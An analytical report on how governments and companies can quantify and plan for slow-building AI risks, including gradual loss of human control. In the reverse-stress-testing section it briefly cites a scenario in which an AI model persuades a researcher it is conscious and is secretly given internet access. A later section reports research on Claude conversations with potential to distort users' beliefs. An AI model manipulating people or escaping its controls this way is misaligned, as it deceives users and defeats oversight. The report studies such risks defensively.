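Most companies outside the AI industry keep their risk registers confidential. Their annual reports give some clues, because companies listed on US stock exchanges must describe the main risks of investing in them. But they don't have to publish a probability, an assessment window or an internal rating for each risk. Companies also have a legal incentive to mention many risks, since investors may sue them for leaving one out. A paragraph about AI in an annual report therefore doesn't show how much the board discussed it, if at all.

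Surveys such as the World Economic Forum's, which ranks risks over two and ten years, record individuals' opinions about the world rather than what is in company risk registers. A manager could consider AI a grave long-term danger and still work from a register that looks one year ahead. Neither these surveys nor annual reports can show how often companies rank slow-building AI risks below smaller, nearer ones.

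Company registers are also likely to rate these risks low for a reason unrelated to time. They usually measure harm to the company, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. For example, a company worth £5bn might compare the £1,000bn AI catastrophe with a data breach that would cost it £200m and has a 20% chance of happening in any five-year period.

| | Five years | Ten years |
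|---|---|---|
| Company's expected loss from data breach | £40m | £72m |
| Company's largest possible expected loss from AI catastrophe | £31m | £955m |
| Society's expected loss from AI catastrophe | £6.2bn | £191bn |

The company would rank the breach first over five years even with accurate probabilities and no matrix. That ranking makes sense for the company because most of the catastrophe's harm would fall on other people. Over ten years, the AI catastrophe ranks first, but the company still has little reason to pay for prevention, because the probability of the catastrophe would barely change even if it stopped using AI altogether. By contrast, it could halve its risk from data breaches by spending more on its own security.

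Executives may also have shorter horizons than their shareholders. If a chief executive's bonus depends on the next three years of profit, keeping staff who can work without AI looks like a cost with no return, even if it would benefit the company in year eight. A board could correct this by delaying part of the bonus, but that wouldn't address losses borne by people outside the company.

A longer time horizon in every company's risk register would therefore help companies protect themselves, for instance by keeping enough skilled staff to survive an AI failure, but it would not make any of them responsible for the combined effect of thousands of companies making the same choice. A single AI developer, by contrast, can substantially change how capable the most advanced systems are and how safely it releases its own.

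## Ranking by probability and loss over several horizons

Officials willing to put even rough numbers on a risk can do without a matrix. They can estimate how likely the harm is in each year and how large it might be, then calculate the expected loss over several periods. These estimates will be poor for an AI catastrophe, but they can still be useful because some decisions are the same across a very wide range of estimates.

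### From categories to numbers

Risk analysts traditionally ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds a fourth question about the time horizon over which the events might happen. To cover all four, a register entry needs a defined scenario, a probability for each year, a range of possible losses and at least one time horizon. The probabilities and losses should have low, central and high values.

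Suppose the assessors in the running example think that the AI catastrophe's starting probability of 0.02% could be ten times too high or ten times too low. The expected losses are then:

| | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | £0.8bn | £1.8bn | £3.4bn |
| AI catastrophe, low estimate | £0.06bn | £0.6bn | £20bn |
| AI catastrophe, central estimate | £0.6bn | £6.2bn | £191bn |
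| AI catastrophe, high estimate | £6.0bn | £61bn | £1,000bn |

(On the high estimate, the yearly probability would pass 100% in year ten, so the table treats the catastrophe as certain by then.)

Over two or five years, either risk could be larger, depending on which estimate is right. Over ten years, even the low AI estimate is about six times the flood's expected loss. A ranking over a single window would not show this difference, which is a good reason to publish rankings over several.

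The model behind the numbers also has to let the yearly risk change. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a standard model from insurance, in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from a random number of events:

L(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events by time t, and each Z is the size of one loss. In the model, which the paper describes as simplistic, events arrive at a constant average rate. An assessor using the model for a slow-building risk would need to replace the constant rate with a rising one.

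### Publishing expected losses instead of a matrix

Boyd and Wilson want governments to stop presenting national risks in a matrix and instead rank them by expected consequences, using agreed types of scenario, an agreed period and an agreed discount rate. One of their six hypothetical risks has 20 times the expected deaths of another, but a matrix puts both in its top-priority region.

They also suggest a treemap, a chart that shows each risk as a rectangle sized in proportion to the risk. In a treemap of deaths from disasters this century, Covid-19 would fill about 95% of the space, even using the conservative official death toll. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which each killed about 200,000 people, would be in the remaining 5%. A risk matrix might place a pandemic only a cell or two away from an earthquake.

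A treemap of future risks would be harder to draw, because each rectangle can show only one value and the AI estimates above span a factor of 50 over ten years. Boyd and Wilson accept that any chart can hide uncertainty. They want experts and the public to examine the assumptions first, then the estimates, and then the priorities. Their proposal would be better if it used several agreed time horizons.

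### The loss exceedance curve

Expected loss is an average, so a frequent moderate loss and a rare enormous one can have the same expected loss. A loss exceedance curve distinguishes them by showing the probability of losing more than each amount within a stated period.

To draw one, assessors need a range of losses instead of a single figure. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 50% chance of costing £200bn, a 40% chance of costing £1,000bn and a 10% chance of costing £5,000bn. The average is still £1,000bn. Suppose also that 80% of major floods cost £5bn and 20% cost £30bn, which keeps their average at £10bn. These are some points on the curves:

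| Chance of an event costing more than | Flood, ten years | AI, five years | AI, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1bn | 33.5% | 0.62% | 19.1% |
| £10bn | 7.7% | 0.62% | 19.1% |
| £100bn | 0% | 0.62% | 19.1% |
| £500bn | 0% | 0.31% | 9.6% |
| £2,000bn | 0% | 0.06% | 1.9% |

Over ten years, a flood is more likely than AI to cause a loss above £1bn, but AI is more likely to cause a loss above £10bn. A minister can see both facts without deciding which risk is "higher".

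The area under the AI curve equals its expected loss, £191bn. Half of that comes from the £5,000bn outcome, which has a 1.9% chance of happening in ten years. An assessor who rated a reasonable worst case of £1,000bn would leave out that half.

The curve can also cover harm that isn't tied to a single event, so assessors don't have to say when gradual loss of control "occurs". They can estimate how much growing dependence on AI will have cost by the end of 2036, whether through one long outage or thousands of small failures. They might estimate a 20% chance that the cost exceeds £50bn and a 2% chance that it exceeds £1,000bn. These would be guesses, but they would answer a clearer question than the one on a matrix.

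### Should the government pay for a safeguard?

Suppose a programme costs £5bn, takes six years to develop and then halves the yearly probability of the AI catastrophe. If the government starts now, the programme takes effect in year seven, and the probability in year ten falls from 10.24% to 5.12%. The probability over the full ten years falls from 19.1% to about 10.5%, which cuts the expected loss by roughly £87bn, more than 17 times the programme's cost. By comparison, preventing every flood for ten years would save £3.4bn.

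The saving shrinks quickly if the government waits:

| When the programme starts | Expected loss avoided within ten years |
|---|---|
| Now | £87bn |
| After one year | £81bn |
| After two years | £69bn |
| After three years | £46bn |
| After four years | £0 |

A programme that started after year four would not be ready until the end of year ten. If the risk kept doubling, it would still avoid about £83bn of expected loss in year 11 alone.

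The horizon matters as much for judging the programme as for rating the risk. If the programme started today, it would save nothing over five years because it would still be unfinished. A department that counted only five years of benefits would therefore reject it, however high the probability of catastrophe. Over seven years, the programme would save £6.3bn and just pay for itself.

Changing the starting probability by a factor of ten in either direction doesn't change the decision, but changing the growth rate can:

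| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Saving within ten years | Worth £5bn? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.002% and doubles | £9.5bn | Yes |
| Starts at 0.02% and doubles | £87bn | Yes |
| Starts at 0.2% and doubles | £267bn | Yes |
| Starts at 0.02%, doubles until year five, then stays level | £6.3bn | Just |
| Starts at 0.02% and grows by 20% a year | £1.6bn | No |
| Stays at 0.02% | £0.4bn | No |

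The government could therefore leave a hundredfold disagreement about today's risk unresolved, but it would need to know whether the risk is growing quickly. Research on that question would be more useful than a better estimate of the first year's risk. The horizon also matters, because with growth of 20% a year the programme would save about £17bn over 20 years and so eventually pay for itself.

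The government can then apply a discount rate openly. At 3%, the saving in the central case falls from £87bn to £66bn. At 11.6%, the rate implied by the proximity multiplier for harm ten years away, it falls to £32bn. The choice of rate changes the decision only when the saving is already close to the programme's cost. If the starting probability were ten times lower, the programme would save £7.2bn at 3% but £3.5bn at 11.6%, which is less than it would cost if the government paid in advance.

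The programme's effect may be the least certain number. One country's £5bn is unlikely to halve a worldwide risk, but in the central case, cutting the yearly probability by only 3% would cover the cost. If the starting probability and the cost of the catastrophe were both ten times lower, the programme would save less than £1bn, which could reverse the decision.

Officials could run the same calculation on published forecasts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress figures of 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. A programme that halved the risk from the end of 2032 would cut the probability by about 0.4 percentage points by 2050. If the loss were £1,000bn, that cut would be worth about £4bn, slightly less than the programme costs. But the forecast is for the death of more than a tenth of humanity. A tenth of Britain's population is about 7 million people. If that many died and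 the government valued preventing each death at £2m (an illustrative figure), the loss would be £14,000bn and the cut would be worth about £58bn, so the decision depends on the size of the loss.

### Models of AI-assisted cyber attacks

The most detailed attempt to estimate AI risk in this way concerns cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates a yearly expected loss from four factors:

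expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Small changes in these factors can combine into a large change in expected loss. Suppose ten groups each make five attacks a year, a tenth of the attacks succeed, and each success costs £2m. The expected loss is £10m a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, that would rise to about £51m.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI. They then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular tasks in two standard tests of hacking ability. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the estimated ranges, to produce a distribution of yearly losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general method, relies on expert judgement because historical data is so scarce.

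The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware against large companies. Part of that fall may be spurious. Murray and colleagues took most of their estimates from a language model playing the role of various experts, and its ranges were often narrower than those for attacks without AI, which lowered the averages.

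Nine human experts also estimated one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, so their answers can be compared with those of the simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied through the model, so the two groups' estimates of how much AI raises total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

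Their design is still promising for risks that grow over time, because it ties the size of the risk to what AI can do. If forecasters can estimate when AI systems will complete the harder test tasks, assessors can use those dates to estimate how the risk rises each year. But the models cover only economic damage from cyber attacks, not the chance of a takeover or the harm from growing dependence on AI.

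### Probabilistic risk assessment and risk tiers

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. They break an accident into steps, estimate a probability for each and combine them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply this to general-purpose AI systems. Assessors work through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the outside world, and trace how each could lead to harm. A simple chain might be:

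P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

They then choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, over a stated period. The likelihood levels are very broad. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls this kind of approach semi-quantitative and notes that precise measurement isn't always feasible.

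Assessors can use the method to represent harm that builds slowly by considering how small harms add up, spread between institutions or become entrenched. In one example, a biased diagnostic system causes minor errors, other health providers adopt similar systems, and medical practice adapts to rely on them until whole groups of patients are worse off.

The final step uses a table to convert each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, which brings back some of the faults of a matrix. The £5bn programme would change the ten-year odds of catastrophe from about 1:4 to about 1:9. Both are in the top likelihood band, so the rating would stay the same despite a saving of £87bn. The summary also takes the highest risk in each group of scenarios instead of adding the risks up. That stops minor risks from diluting a severe one, but it understates the total when a group contains many moderate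 risks. Assessors could avoid both problems by publishing the estimates behind the levels.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of experts convened by an Oxford research group, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards fixed in advance for each tier. To assign a tier, developers would use numbers where they can, detailed scenarios where the numbers are too uncertain, and tests of ability as a last resort. Numbers suit cyber attacks, because there are records of past incidents, but not yet loss of control, because its possible outcomes vary so much.

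To illustrate a tier, Caputo and colleagues suggest that society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance. They don't give a time period for these figures. In the running example, the risk of AI catastrophe would be acceptable over five years, when it is 0.62%, but not over ten, when it is 19.1%. A tier also needs a limit on the total risk from all developers, as Caputo and colleagues recognise. If ten companies each ran a separate 0.9% risk, each would be under the 1% limit, but the chance of at least one serious harm would be almost 9%.

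### What the modellers can't yet do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list obstacles to modelling AI risk. Many of them particularly affect slow-building risks. Most current models assume a fixed attack and fixed defences, although attackers and defenders keep adapting. Modellers could include changes over time, but each addition means more numbers to estimate. The experts generally preferred to update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, and not only on fixed dates.

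Another problem is that the steps in a model are often related. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has a 3% chance of success. If the same AI ability determines success at every step, the chance is 50%. A model with five steps has ten pairs of steps that might be related, and a model with ten steps has 45. Most current models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

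Many models may also give only a lower bound on risk, since they cover only a few of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound can justify a safeguard that already looks worthwhile, but it can't show that a system is safe. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyber attacks, weapons and some kinds of loss of control, and leave out worker displacement. Much of the accumulative hypothesis therefore still has no model.

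Researchers can't check these models against past catastrophes the way insurers check flood models against flood records. They can test parts of the models, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They can also build several models and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models might give different figures for the yearly damage but the same answer about which of three safeguards is best. For a government choosing between safeguards, that shared answer may matter most.

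### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The chapter *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* calls the quantification of existential risk speculative, because human extinction would be unprecedented and could result from interactions between systems that are hard to model. A figure as precise as 19.1% might make such an estimate seem more reliable than it is.

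*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* treats an expert's probability as a description of how uncertain the expert is. On this view, it makes no sense to object that "we don't know the probabilities", because there is no true figure for the expert to find. This is a good defence of asking experts for numbers, but it doesn't make the numbers accurate.

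A better test is whether the error would change the decision. The £5bn programme passes with any starting probability above about 0.001%, so it hardly matters that nobody can distinguish 0.02% from 0.03%. The estimate would be useless if the decision changed at 0.025%. A register should round its figures to reflect this uncertainty. It should say "about 20%, and plausibly anywhere from 2% to near certainty" rather than 19.1%, which implies more precision than the estimate has.

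Jackson and colleagues report that people at the workshop doubted whether complex models are worthwhile when the data are so poor, since extra steps can make a result seem more accurate while adding more guesses.

Readers also need to know what an estimate is based on. *Out of sight but still in mind* recommends judging the strength of the knowledge behind a probability as well as the probability itself. It warns against disregarding a severe event just because its estimated probability is low, when that estimate is based on very little knowledge.

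### Can experts be trusted to supply them?

Experts tend to be too sure of themselves. The National Academies describe a study in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. The true value fell outside 41% of the ranges. After a round of feedback, it still fell outside 23%.

People also often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. A reader of Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 might judge the sequence of cyberattack, market crash and unrest more probable than the cyberattack alone, but a sequence can't be more probable than any of its parts. People also overestimate the probability of events that are easy to picture, which probably favours sudden takeovers over gradual decline. But they can overlook possibilities that nobody lists, which lowers their estimates. In one experiment, the estimated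 share of deaths from unnatural causes was about 70% higher when it was the sum of separate estimates for accidents, murders and other unnatural causes.

One remedy, developed by Roger Cooke, is to ask experts some questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. This often leaves some experts with no weight. For AI, the test questions could be about next year's progress, but someone who predicts that well may have no special insight into a catastrophe in 2036. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether skilled general forecasters could replace specialists.

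These are reasons to widen the ranges and record how experts reached them. Returning to a matrix wouldn't remove the biases, because, as Wall pointed out, experts have the same ones when they choose a category.

### Can tiny probabilities take over the ranking?

Ranking by expected loss could let an improbable but enormous loss outrank everything else. Suppose a disaster would cost £1,000,000bn and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening within ten years. Its expected loss is £10bn, three times the flood's. If the chance is instead 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is £0.1bn. Nobody could tell these probabilities apart, so the disaster's place in the ranking would be arbitrary.

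People judge such cases poorly by intuition. The National Academies describe research on "probability neglect", in which the fear of a vivid outcome barely changes as its probability falls from 99% to 1%. An exceedance curve helps because it shows how much of an expected loss comes from the most extreme outcomes. Without its £5,000bn outcome, the AI catastrophe in the running example would still have a ten-year expected loss of about £96bn and would still rank above the flood.

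Besides ranking the risks, it helps to rank safeguards by the loss they avoid per pound spent. Anyone who invents a huge disaster must then name a measure that would make it less likely and explain why it would work. Many far-fetched risks would fail this test. An AI safeguard could also fail it if nobody had good evidence that it would reduce the risk.

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes, the size of the possible harm and a reasoned case that it is plausible matter more than a precise probability. Their approach works when every plausible probability leads to the same decision, as it does for the £5bn programme if the risk keeps doubling. When the plausible probabilities run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million and the decision changes somewhere within that range, the government can't decide by expected loss and needs a method that relies less on probabilities.

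## Planning when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A government can choose a sensible plan without agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. It can look for a plan that works acceptably well in many possible futures, or decide in advance what evidence would make it change course. It can also work backwards from the catastrophe to its possible causes, or test how well the country would cope.

### Robust decision making

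Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for long-range problems on which experts disagree about both the odds and the right model. Analysts begin with the available plans instead of a forecast. They then:

1. agree on what would count as failure, such as a total cost above £100bn
2. calculate how each plan turns out under many combinations of assumptions, often thousands
3. look for what the failures have in common
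4. change the plan to deal with those failures, and test it again

Suppose a government is worried that essential services will become dependent on AI. It could do nothing, spend £5bn on small crews that can run the most important services by hand, or spend £60bn to keep every service able to work without AI. These are the total costs, in invented figures, under three of the futures it might test:

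| Future | Do nothing | Small crews | Full backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use stays limited | £0 | £5bn | £60bn |
| Heavy dependence, then a one-month outage | £120bn | £20bn | £65bn |
| Heavy dependence, then a one-year outage | £400bn | £130bn | £90bn |

The small crews cost more than £100bn only in the last row. If their cost rises steadily with the length of the outage, it passes £100bn at nine months. The government can use this result without knowing how likely an outage is, by asking engineers whether a nine-month outage is credible and whether the crews could train enough replacements in that time.

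Analysts often compare plans by regret, the gap between what a plan costs and what the best plan would have cost in the same future. The small crews have a maximum regret of £40bn, in the one-year outage, and the full backup has a maximum regret of £60bn, in the future where nobody needs it. A government that wants to minimise its maximum regret would therefore choose the crews, while one that wants to minimise its highest possible cost would choose the full backup. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on climate economics, describes the second, worst-case rule as often too conservative, and concludes that no method of this kind gives policymakers a unique answer.

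The choice of futures matters as much as the rule. If the government added a five-year outage that cost £600bn with the crews and £200bn with the full backup, both rules would favour the full backup. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by adding or removing futures. Analysts can also all overlook the same future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment commonly assume uninterrupted technological progress, so a fair test should include futures in which progress stalls.

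Some evidence suggests that this approach changes recommendations. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) found that minimising maximum regret across competing climate models favoured faster emissions cuts, though this was a modelling result, not a government decision. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI emergencies, prioritising preparations that help in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. No government is known to have changed an AI policy because of such a test.

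### Adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway is a plan that sets out later decisions in advance. Planners work out when each measure would stop being enough, how long it would take to replace, and which indicator would change early enough for them to act. They begin with actions that are useful in most futures and switch to a stronger measure when the indicator reaches a trigger value.

The best-known example is the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency published in 2012 to protect London and the estuary from tidal floods. The agency didn't know how far the sea would rise this century, so it didn't commit to building a new barrier. It planned to maintain and improve the existing defences, keep land available for later ones, and monitor ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences. In 2023, after a ten-year review, it brought forward the deadline for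 raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. This is good evidence that a planned review can change a schedule, although most of the building is still to come.

The same method could apply to a ministry that uses AI to draft its rules. Suppose the ministry tests every year how many of its teams can do their essential work without AI. If the share fell below 20%, too few experienced people would remain to train the others. For an indicator that is falling towards a limit,

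trigger = limit + yearly fall × lead time

If the share falls by 5 percentage points a year and retraining takes six years, the ministry has to start when the share is at 50% (20 + 5 × 6) to finish by the time it reaches 20%. If the share falls by 10 points a year, the ministry has to start at 80%. An official who waited until the share looked alarming, at 30% for example, would start too late in either case.

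This method depends on an indicator with a known connection to the harm. Engineers have long records of water levels in the Thames and can calculate what level would overtop a wall. There is no comparable record of dependence on AI, and the 20% limit is a guess.

Governments may also promise to adapt without saying when. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) found that prominent AI governance frameworks have mechanisms for change but don't specify what information should trigger it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence and revising controls as more arrives. That is reasonable, but an official with other priorities can put off revisions indefinitely unless the plan names a trigger.

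### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts with an organisation's failure and works back to what could have caused it, whereas a normal stress test starts with a shock and checks whether the organisation would survive it. British regulators introduced reverse stress tests for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Koessler and Schuett recommend a similar technique to AI companies, called the fishbone method. People draw a diagram from a risk back to its sources by repeatedly asking how each step might occur.

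For gradual loss of control, the starting point could be a government that can no longer take back decisions from AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose their influence and also to have no realistic way of restoring it. The test can therefore concentrate on what would prevent a recovery:

- Nobody remembers how to do the work. Before that, experienced staff retired, and before that, ministries stopped hiring juniors.
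- Essential services can't survive the interruption. Before that, their operators closed the manual systems to save money.
- The government has little reason to try. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares this to oil states that don't depend on their citizens' labour for revenue. If governments came to depend on taxing AI instead of workers, they could lose their incentive to look after citizens, so the paper argues for passing the tax before that happens.

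The team keeps going until it reaches something that an official could observe or prevent this year, such as a ministry cancelling its graduate intake. Officials then have a decision to make today about a distant catastrophe, and nobody has to say whether it would happen in 2035 or 2055.

Working backwards can also uncover ways that safeguards fail slowly. Koessler and Schuett describe a related engineering method, system-theoretic process analysis, for tracing why controls might not work. In one of their examples, a researcher becomes falsely convinced, over many conversations, that an AI model is conscious, and secretly gives it internet access. A team that listed only technical faults would probably miss this.

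The main weakness of a reverse stress test is that it covers only the routes to catastrophe that people think of. People may also spend weeks on an elaborate route that is almost impossible, because the method doesn't estimate how likely each route is. No government or company is known to have changed a decision about AI because of a reverse stress test.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger commits a developer or government to act when an AI system passes a specified test, whatever the date. Before a system reaches the threshold, someone has to choose the ability, design the test, set the threshold and prepare the response. The company frameworks described earlier work this way, and a government could use the same method for its own plans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests abandoning plans that assume slow progress if AI systems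 either independently complete software projects lasting several weeks or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

A trigger is useful when forecasters disagree. An official who expects human-level AI in 2050 and one who expects it in 2029 can agree on what to do if a system passes the test, and the one who expects it later has little to lose by agreeing.

Capability triggers have the best evidence of changing a decision about AI, which comes from OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% in the week after the restrictions began. But the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. The trigger changed which models OpenAI worked on but hardly changed the total amount of work. That is enough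 if the danger comes from one model, but it does little to slow AI development as a whole.

A precise threshold may also measure the wrong thing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an AI researcher who worried that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the underlying risk. This is a particular problem for accumulative harm, which can grow without AI systems gaining any new ability that a test could detect.

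### Vulnerability in place of likelihood

Koessler and Schuett suggest that organisations facing very uncertain risks could keep the risk matrix but plot impact against vulnerability instead of likelihood. Assessors would rate vulnerability as low, medium or high, based mainly on whether there are controls to prevent the harm or limit the damage, and how well those controls work.

For example, a power company that practises running its network without AI every year, and succeeds each time, would have a low vulnerability. A benefits agency whose staff last calculated payments by hand ten years ago would have a high one. If a long AI failure would do equal harm in both places, the agency should get help first. Nobody has to estimate when the failure will happen to decide this, so the problem won't be missed because the assessment window is short.

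But the vulnerability rating describes only the present. A power company that stops its exercises may keep its "low" rating until someone checks again, so the register also needs to record whether vulnerability is rising. A country can also be highly vulnerable to something that will almost certainly never happen. A matrix without likelihood would rank a large meteor strike very high, for instance, because the country has few defences against one.

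This approach also keeps some faults of the ordinary matrix. Its three broad categories still hide large differences between risks. If vulnerability scores include how fast a risk develops, as Koessler and Schuett suggest, sudden harms could again get priority over slow-building ones. The British pilot on the country's ability to respond may eventually show whether the approach changes priorities, but there is no such evidence for AI yet.

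### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it does with time | Where it fails | Known effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision making | A model of each plan and a wide range of futures | Tests early and late versions of a risk | Analysts leave out an important future | Changed a recommendation in a climate model; none for AI |
| Adaptive pathways | Indicators, limits and lead times | Works back from a limit to the latest safe start | The indicator moves too late | Changed the Thames schedule; none for AI |
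| Reverse stress testing | A defined catastrophe and people who know the system | Traces a distant harm to present choices | Nobody thinks of the route that matters | None for AI |
| Capability triggers | Reliable tests and a prepared response | Replaces dates with test results | Harm grows without new abilities, or work moves to other models | Led OpenAI to restrict Astra |
| Vulnerability matrix | Honest tests of existing safeguards | Rates the present situation | Far-fetched threats rank high | None for AI |

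Planners can also combine these methods, using a reverse stress test to suggest what to monitor, an adaptive pathway to turn those indicators into triggers for a response, and robust decision making to test whether the response would work.

### A register entry for gradual loss of human control

The entry below combines the methods for a national register. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
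|---|---|
| Risk | The government can no longer take back important decisions from AI systems |
| Pathway | Ministries delegate work to AI; experienced staff leave; nobody trains successors; essential services come to rely on the systems; an interruption becomes too costly |
| Impact | Catastrophic |
| Vulnerability | Medium: most teams can still work without AI, but only some ministries have a plan for doing so |
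| Main indicator | Share of teams that complete their essential work in an unannounced exercise without AI: 85%, falling by 5 points a year |
| Supporting indicators | Number of trainees learning the work by hand; days needed to restore each essential service without AI |
| Limit | 20% of teams |
| Action now | Keep a small trained unit in every ministry |
| Main trigger | At 50%, begin a full retraining programme |
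| Capability trigger | If an AI system can complete a whole area of work without correction, the ministry may hand that work over only after passing an exercise |
| Lead time | Six years, including one year to approve the money |
| Owner | The Cabinet Office's senior official for resilience |
| Review date | 1 December 2027, or immediately if any ministry fails two exercises in a row |

The entry has no likelihood score, so an official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10% could both sign it. It also has no five-year window. At the present rate, the indicator would reach its trigger in seven years and its limit in 13, leaving just enough time for the retraining.

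That calculation fails if the decline speeds up. Suppose the share falls by 10 points in the next year, to 75%, and keeps falling at that rate. The trigger should then have been 80%, so the government has already missed it. If retraining started when the share was 75%, the share would reach 20% in five and a half years, six months before the programme finished. A careful owner would choose a trigger above 50% or run the exercises more often than once a year.

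The entry covers only one pathway. Exercises in ministries wouldn't detect the loss of paid work that Chin describes, so this second pathway would need its own indicators, such as household incomes, and perhaps a different owner.

An unscored entry could also lose out to scored risks when ministers divide the budget, as AI may now on Britain's list of chronic risks. Agreeing on the retraining money in advance would help, because the entry's owner wouldn't have to argue over priorities again when the trigger is reached.

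### Finding indicators that move early enough

An indicator is useful only if it changes while there is still time to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, proposes measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of legislation. But it leaves open where the tipping points are, so nobody can yet say at what values it would be too late to respond.

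Employment is an obvious indicator to watch but may give little warning. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that labour-market projections point to a change in the kinds of work people do, not the disappearance of human work. Even if these projections are right, a ministry could employ as many people as before and have no one who could draft a rule without AI.

The best measurements so far come from AI research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The paper recommends reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

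Companies have begun to publish related figures. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said at what value it would impose limits.

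Some of these quantities are hard to measure well enough to use as triggers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also warned that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR asks Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning.

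METR later studied the pace of progress inside Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A government that had set a trigger at double the earlier rate couldn't have told whether Anthropic had passed it.

Human attention may be a better early indicator than AI output. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes from 224 organisations with public AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their original level for code with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other code. Regular contributors' median output nearly tripled over roughly the same period, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before on far more code. The fall doesn't prove that reviewers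 understood less, because some of the code may have needed fewer comments. Public projects may also differ from work inside the leading companies.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed.

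Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that relied on customer satisfaction would therefore mistake this warning sign for an improvement.

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The exercises in the sample entry should therefore test only the work a government would need to do to take back its decisions.

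Nobody has measured that. The closest published design is the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies, which no company has tried. Independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, who have to explain it without AI assistance and with too little notice to cram. If they fail, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem. If a quarter of projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

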